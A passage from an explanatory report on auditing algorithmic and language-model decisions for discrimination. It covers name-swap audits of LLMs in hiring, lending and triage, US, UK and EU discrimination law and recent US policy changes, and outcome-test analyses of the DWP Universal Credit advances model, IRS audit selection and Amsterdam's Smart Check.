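Changing the label is more informative for systems that read text. A language model given a résumé or a loan application can infer race and sex from the name, even if nobody intended it to use them. Auditors have borrowed a method economists use to test human employers, sending out fictitious applications that are identical except for the name.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists some audits that found models favouring women and minorities, and others that found penalties against minority applicants, even though many used the same method of asking about one applicant at a time. The audits differed in their models, names and applications, so comparing them cannot show why their results conflict. Another 2026 study, on charitable aid, offered an explanation. It found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests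 one by one but ranked some minority groups lower when comparing requests side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications in each field, put each under 40 names chosen to signal race and sex, and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model judged the applications by rating them from 1 to 5, by giving a yes-or-no decision, and by ranking them in sets of four.

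The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants with the same résumé, about half the advantage in the charity study, and shortlisted the two groups at almost the same rate. After collecting more hiring data, the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty for Black candidates of more than 0.052 places. They could not rule out a somewhat larger penalty in lending or triage.

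The order of the candidates had an effect at least as large as any found for race or sex. Models ranked the candidate listed first 0.11 places higher on average, or 0.09 standard deviations, while the largest demographic gap in the rankings was 0.05. The difference between those two effects could be due to chance. But an auditor who always listed white applicants first could report a racial bias that came entirely from the order of the list.

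When asked afterwards what the request was for, models also usually identified the simplest version as a test of fairness or bias. In this version, the four applications in a set were identical except for the names, and the models always ranked them equal. They also ranked applicants equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may show only that the applications were otherwise the same. The rankings became informative only when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. In that version, only 2% of the models' responses mentioned a test unprompted.

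The researchers almost mistook a difference in résumé quality for discrimination, which is the kind of error the method should prevent. When they reworded the instructions for part of the hiring test, the raw scores suggested a gap of 0.32 points against Black applicants. In that subset, Black names happened to be on weaker résumés. Comparing names on the same résumés reduced the gap to 0.01 points.

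Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their method could find a real bias by adding artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They recovered a gap of half a place almost exactly but could not reliably detect one of a tenth of a place, so small biases may remain. A name is also a weaker signal of race than a photograph or a dialect. Since invented applicants never start a job or repay a loan, none of these audits can show whether a model applies the same threshold to real members of each group.

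### How US courts use the numbers

Disparate treatment requires intent, and knowing that a rule will harm a group is not enough. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs when almost all veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the legislature had acted "in spite of" the effect on women, not "because of" it. By that standard, a lender that learned its credit-union deduction excluded B but kept it for an honest business reason would not be liable for disparate treatment.

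Plaintiffs seldom have a document that states the motive, so they often use statistics as indirect evidence. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted that a large enough disparity in hiring can by itself establish an initial case of systematic discrimination. The Court also restricted the benchmark test to qualified people, comparing the teachers the district hired with the qualified teachers in the area rather than with the district's pupils.

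Statistics carry less weight when one person alleges discrimination in their own case. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. It found that defendants were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence if the victim was white, after adjusting for dozens of other factors. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound but rejected the claim, because the study did not prove that anyone in McCleskey's own case had acted with a racial purpose.

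A robust outcome test should be stronger evidence of intent than a gap in decision rates. If the MLRP holds, it counts against the defence that one group had fewer good applicants. The defendant could still claim an honest mistake, so a plaintiff would also need evidence such as internal messages, the history of the formula, or decisions that change with the label.

In a disparate impact case, by contrast, the rates can supply most of the plaintiff's evidence. Once a plaintiff has traced a statistically significant disparity to a specific policy, the defendant has to justify that policy. Coots and colleagues explain that creditworthiness is the only justification courts have accepted in lending cases. A federal court in Massachusetts rejected "market forces" as a justification in 2008, so a lender could not defend charging a group higher prices by arguing that its members were willing to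 pay them. Courts have not yet applied these principles to prices set by an algorithm.

Decision rates therefore matter most at the first step and success rates at the second. A plaintiff could challenge the credit-union deduction by pointing to approval rates of 90% and 30%. The lender would have to connect the deduction to creditworthiness, but its own records would show that B's borrowers with a score of 0.5 repay 70% of the time. Even without such records, the lender might lose. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) cites a 2021 settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already worked as drivers.

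### Federal policy since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), agencies must give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and review pending cases and consent judgments that rely on this kind of liability. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect on each prohibition depends on whether that prohibition comes from a statute.

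The order has most affected programmes that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in these programmes, but the rules against disparate impact were in agency regulations, which private plaintiffs have not been able to sue under since 2001. Once an agency rescinds its regulation, little protection against disparate impact is left. The Justice Department rescinded its regulation in December 2025. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar rule from the health department.

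Employment is different because in 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment part of the same act. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The Justice Department argues that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. Under the opinion, disparate impact would serve only as a means "to smoke out intentional discrimination", as quoted in *DOJ*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. The opinion also calls for stricter proof that a specific policy caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

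Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, replies that the law prohibits only unjustified disparities and protects workers of every race, so employers need not favour anyone. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the EEOC and changes neither the statute nor any court ruling. Workers can still sue, and a court has preliminarily approved a nationwide group claim of age discrimination over screening software made by Workday.

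The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule may soon be rescinded. The government's personnel office, OPM, has removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 on rescinding the main parts of the guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. As of early December, the commission does not appear to have voted. In October, the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records.

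In credit, the CFPB asserts in its new regulation that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact, but courts may not accept that reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The bureau adopted the regulation as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Even before the regulation took effect, the bureau had told Congress that its examiners were looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead of disparate impact, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In October, the National Urban League filed the second lawsuit against the regulation, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending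 Rules*.

If the regulation survives, the online platform's dilemma largely disappears under federal credit law, but this would not help the women who overpaid. The platform would have no duty under that law to correct an unintended error, and it still could not add sex to its model. State law may provide some of the missing protection. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

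### Britain and the European Union

British and EU law distinguish direct from indirect discrimination in a similar way, but direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords found direct discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners. It asked whether the man would have been treated differently if he had been a woman, which is very close to the test of changing only the label.

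Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the organisation can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants had lower pass rates in a test they needed for promotion, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the difference in pass rates was enough to require the employer to justify the test, and that the civil servants did not have to explain the difference.

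Accurate statistics do not excuse direct discrimination either. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on their actual risks. A European lender that found the same error as the American platform would therefore probably face the same obstacle if it tried to correct the error by adding sex to its model.

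## What have audits of welfare and tax selection systems found?

Tax offices and welfare agencies use algorithms to choose whom to investigate. An investigation is a burden, like a police search, and it succeeds if it finds fraud or an error. If an agency investigates one group more often than others but a smaller share of those investigations succeed, the two rates together suggest that it investigates that group on weaker grounds.

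### Advance payments in Britain

People who claim Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk. High-scoring requests go to an employee, who approves or refuses them.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the advance requests that the model scored in the year to March 2025, with at most one per claimant, so the pool of requests that could have been referred is known. DWP published referral rates and success rates by group, but only as ratios to a comparison group. It counted a referral as a success if the employee who reviewed it refused the advance.

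| Group | Comparison group | Relative referral rate | Relative rate of correct referrals | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | no verdict |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | no verdict |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | against ages 45–54 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | against ages 55–65 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | against ages 66 and over |
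| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | no verdict |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | no verdict |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | no verdict |

All these differences are statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group were correct little more than half as often. If DWP uses one cut-off for everyone, this is probably because the score overstates older claimants' risk of fraud. The 49-fold figure is less reliable because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data.

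DWP says that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may only appear to come from a certain group. But if fraudsters often posed as older people, referrals of older claimants should have been correct more often. A better defence would be that the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) does not hold. Perhaps many older claimants were just above the cut-off, while fewer younger claimants reached it but some were far above it.

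DWP noticed the conflict between the two rates for older claimants and concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for them. But it wrongly treated two rates that move together as a sign of a "good" outcome. Both rates are lower for couples than for single claimants, so the robust test is inconclusive. If the model refers 2% of single claimants and 40% of those referrals are correct, the ratios imply that it refers 1.7% of couples and that 9.6% of those referrals are correct. A group's threshold can't exceed its success rate, so the threshold for couples would be at most 9.6%. The threshold for single claimants could be the same or much higher.

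The result for non-UK nationals is close to a finding of discrimination against them, because the model referred them more than twice as often as UK nationals and those referrals were not correct more often.

### What DWP did next

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept using the model, but promised to retrain it. It could not test for disparities by race or sex because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The model was still in use that April, and DWP was expected to describe the retraining in an assessment of its effectiveness. DWP wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about that assessment in July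 (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

In August 2026, the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, decided to take no further action. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that DWP had shown the IMA classified information indicating that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This is weak reassurance, because a model can overstate a group's risk without using group membership.

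In October, a member of Parliament asked DWP for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. DWP provided none and replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). DWP may not count an employee's check of an advance as a fraud investigation. By November, DWP was testing another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

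### How random checks reveal what the algorithm misses

An agency that investigates only the cases its algorithm selects never learns how many errors there are in the rest. It can find out by also investigating some of the rest at random. If $d$ is a group's decision rate, $q$ its success rate and $u$ the share of random checks on unselected cases that find an error, the group's base rate is

$$b = d\,q + (1-d)\,u.$$

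An auditor who knows the base rate can calculate the true and false positive rates without extrapolating from lenient judges' decisions or using a model to estimate the missing outcomes.

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims from each of two groups. Its algorithm selects 500 claims from group A and 1,000 from group B, and investigators find errors in 200 of the selected claims from group A and 300 from group B. Staff also check a random sample of 500 unselected claims from each group and find 10 errors in each sample.

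| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rate | 5% | 10% |
| Success rate | 40% | 30% |
| Errors in random checks of unselected claims | 2% | 2% |
| Estimated base rate | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Estimated true positive rate | 51% | 63% |
| Estimated false positive rate | 3.1% | 7.4% |

The first two rows suggest a double standard against B. According to the random checks, B's error rate is only slightly higher than A's, yet people in B with correct claims are more than twice as likely to be investigated as those in A. These estimates are rough. Finding 10 errors in 500 checks is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 3.6%, and A's true positive rate could be anywhere from 37% to 66%. More checks would narrow these ranges, but most would burden people who had done nothing wrong.

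Random checks also give researchers data for building a risk model and checking the MLRP without relying on the agency's past choices.

DWP gives its employees a random sample of low-risk requests mixed with high-risk ones, without telling them the score or that the model made the referral. This matters because reviewers who know that a request scored high may look harder for a reason to refuse it. But DWP's employees still see the claimant's details, so the success rates could reflect their assumptions about age or nationality.

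The share of the model's referrals that were correct was 2.9 times the share of requests in the random sample that were fraudulent. DWP says the sample combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it included the same fraction of each group, because the ratio could not exceed 2 if it included equal numbers from each. If the sample represents all requests, then $q/b = 2.9$, and the true positive rate, $dq/b$, is 2.9 times the referral rate. A model that referred 1% of requests would then catch about 3% of the fraudulent ones.

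Outsiders can't complete this calculation because DWP has withheld the scale of the model's use from its public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Trendall reports that employees refused about 7,000 requests referred by the model over three years, which saved less than £5 million. DWP's fairness assessment also leaves out the random sample's results by age and nationality, which would allow a comparison like the one in the table.

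### Tax audits of Black Americans

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits thousands of randomly chosen tax returns each year to measure how accurately people report their taxes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) combined nearly 72,000 of these audits with records of 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 ordinary audits, so the pool is everyone who filed a return.

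The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then used two of the methods described earlier, the fractional count and the regression on estimated probability, to set limits on the true gap. Let $D$ be 1 if the IRS audits a taxpayer, $G$ be 1 if the taxpayer is Black, $\pi$ be the estimated probability and $\Delta$ be the true gap in audit rates. In large samples,

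$$\text{fractional count} = \Delta - \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(D,G\mid\pi)]}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}, \qquad \text{regression} = \Delta + \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(D,\pi\mid G)]}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}.$$

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. When both are positive, the fractional count underestimates the racial disparity in audit rates and the regression overestimates it. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race, and found that both covariances were positive.

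Elzayn and colleagues (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) found that, by the fractional count, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. The true gap is between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, so the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. The results were similar for other years between 2010 and 2018.

The gap comes mainly from unequal audit rates among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audited about 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of other claimants. An automated system that doesn't use race selected most of the returns audited in this group. Black taxpayers also claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other taxpayers, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap.

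The random audits allowed the researchers to compare taxpayers who had underreported similar amounts. For a given amount $k$ of underreported tax, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid G, k) = \frac{\Pr(k \mid D=1, G)\,\Pr(D=1\mid G)}{\Pr(k\mid G)}.$$

Ordinary audits show how many audited people underreported their tax by a given amount $k$, but only random audits can show how common $k$ is in the whole group. For example, suppose the IRS audits 2% of a group, and 30% of those audits find about $2,000 of underreported tax. If random audits show that 10% of the whole group underreports that amount, then the IRS audits 0.30 × 0.02 / 0.10 = 6% of the people who do. The researchers found a higher audit rate for Black claimants at every level of underreporting.

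Even this gap does not prove a double standard, since the example lender's single threshold also left a gap between equally good payers. To find the cause, the researchers had to examine what the IRS was trying to predict.

### Which errors the algorithm looks for

Suppose one taxpayer wrongly claims a child and receives $4,000 too much in credits. Another hides business income and owes an extra $15,000, only $2,000 of which comes from overclaimed credits. An algorithm that ranks taxpayers by overclaimed credits will place the first higher, while one that ranks them by all underreported tax will place the second higher.

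Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate both kinds of algorithm. They built one model to predict total underreported tax and another to predict overclaimed credits. They then selected the 1.45% of EITC claimants ranked highest by each model, the same share the IRS selected. They also calculated what would happen with perfect knowledge of each return.

| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax |
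|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |

Changing the target reverses the racial gap. Black claimants were more likely to have wrongly claimed a dependent (about 27%, compared with 16% of others), which usually leads to a large reduction in credits. Other claimants filed a disproportionate share of the returns with the largest amounts of hidden business income. The model for overclaimed credits produces almost the same gap as IRS practice. According to government documents, the agency's main programme for selecting these returns looks for people who don't qualify for credits, but its details are confidential.

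Whether the IRS applied a double standard therefore depends on what counts as success. If success means finding the most unpaid tax, the IRS audited many Black claimants while passing over others from whom it could expect to recover more. If success means finding overclaimed credits, a single ranking would produce most of the gap. Prediction errors seem to account for some of the rest, because the gap is larger when claimants are ranked by predicted overclaims than by actual ones. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the available information, such as indicators of child custody, may predict overclaims better for one race than for another.

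An ordinary outcome test could miss how much the choice of target matters. About 90% of the returns selected by the model for total underreporting contained some underreported tax, as did 89% of those selected by the model for credits. If the test counted any underreporting as success, the two models would look about equally good, even though one finds 70% more money per audit.

The IRS has a practical reason to look for overclaimed credits, which is that the audits are cheaper. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, and switching targets would raise the share of audited returns with such income from 3% to 93%. On these averages, audits would find about $180 in underreported tax per dollar spent if the IRS targeted overclaimed credits, and $30 if it switched. An agency with a fixed budget could defend the cheaper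 audits. But even the more expensive ones find far more than they cost, so the case for switching is stronger if Congress will pay for more examiners.

The recorded errors may also be inaccurate. The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by mail and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, so some recorded errors may only reflect unanswered letters. Ordinary audits are also less thorough than random audits, because examiners concentrate on suspicious items instead of checking nearly every line. This would distort the racial comparison only if it affected Black and other taxpayers differently.

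### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Europe, Rotterdam's officials told journalists that they had never tested whether the city's welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam tried much harder to avoid bias in its Smart Check model, which used 15 facts about each welfare application to predict whether it needed investigation. These facts did not include sex, ethnicity or nationality. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. An employee checked the applications that the model flagged, according to the city.

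The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rate: flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Success rate: needed investigation, among those flagged | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
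| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and its flags for them were also correct more often, so the robust outcome test is inconclusive. A plain outcome test would suggest that the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The city instead chose to equalise the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. This share is $d(1-q)$, so an auditor can calculate it from the decision rate and the success rate without knowing how many errors the model missed. But like those two rates, it can differ between groups even when the same threshold applies to everyone.

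The high success rate for non-Dutch applicants does not rule out discrimination by the model. Caseworkers judged which applications needed investigation, which the city admitted was subjective, and the model learned from past investigations that may have been biased. Lighthouse Reports does not mention random checks or say whether investigators knew the scores. The four rates in the table also imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigation. Under the old process, staff flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the tested cases were probably not typical.

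To reduce the gap in false positives, the city changed the weights the model gave to past cases. It increased them for Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and reduced them for the opposite cases. In the test data, this nearly equalised the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap in success rates, and also the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. If the original scores were accurate, the change also introduced a double standard, because the model now flagged Western applicants on weaker evidence than non-Western ones.

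Amsterdam then used the adjusted model on all new applications from June to August 2023. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It led to more investigations than the old process, but the share that found a problem barely changed. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

The unrepresentative training data can explain the extra investigations. More than half of the past cases had needed investigation, so the model learned to expect problems far more often than they occurred. The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If half of the training cases but only 7% of new applications needed investigation, the true odds at that score would be

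$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93} = 0.096,$$

which is a probability of about 9%. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not necessarily have corrected the new gaps between groups. A random sample of incoming applications, investigated before the pilot by staff who did not know the scores, could have exposed both problems before the model affected anyone.
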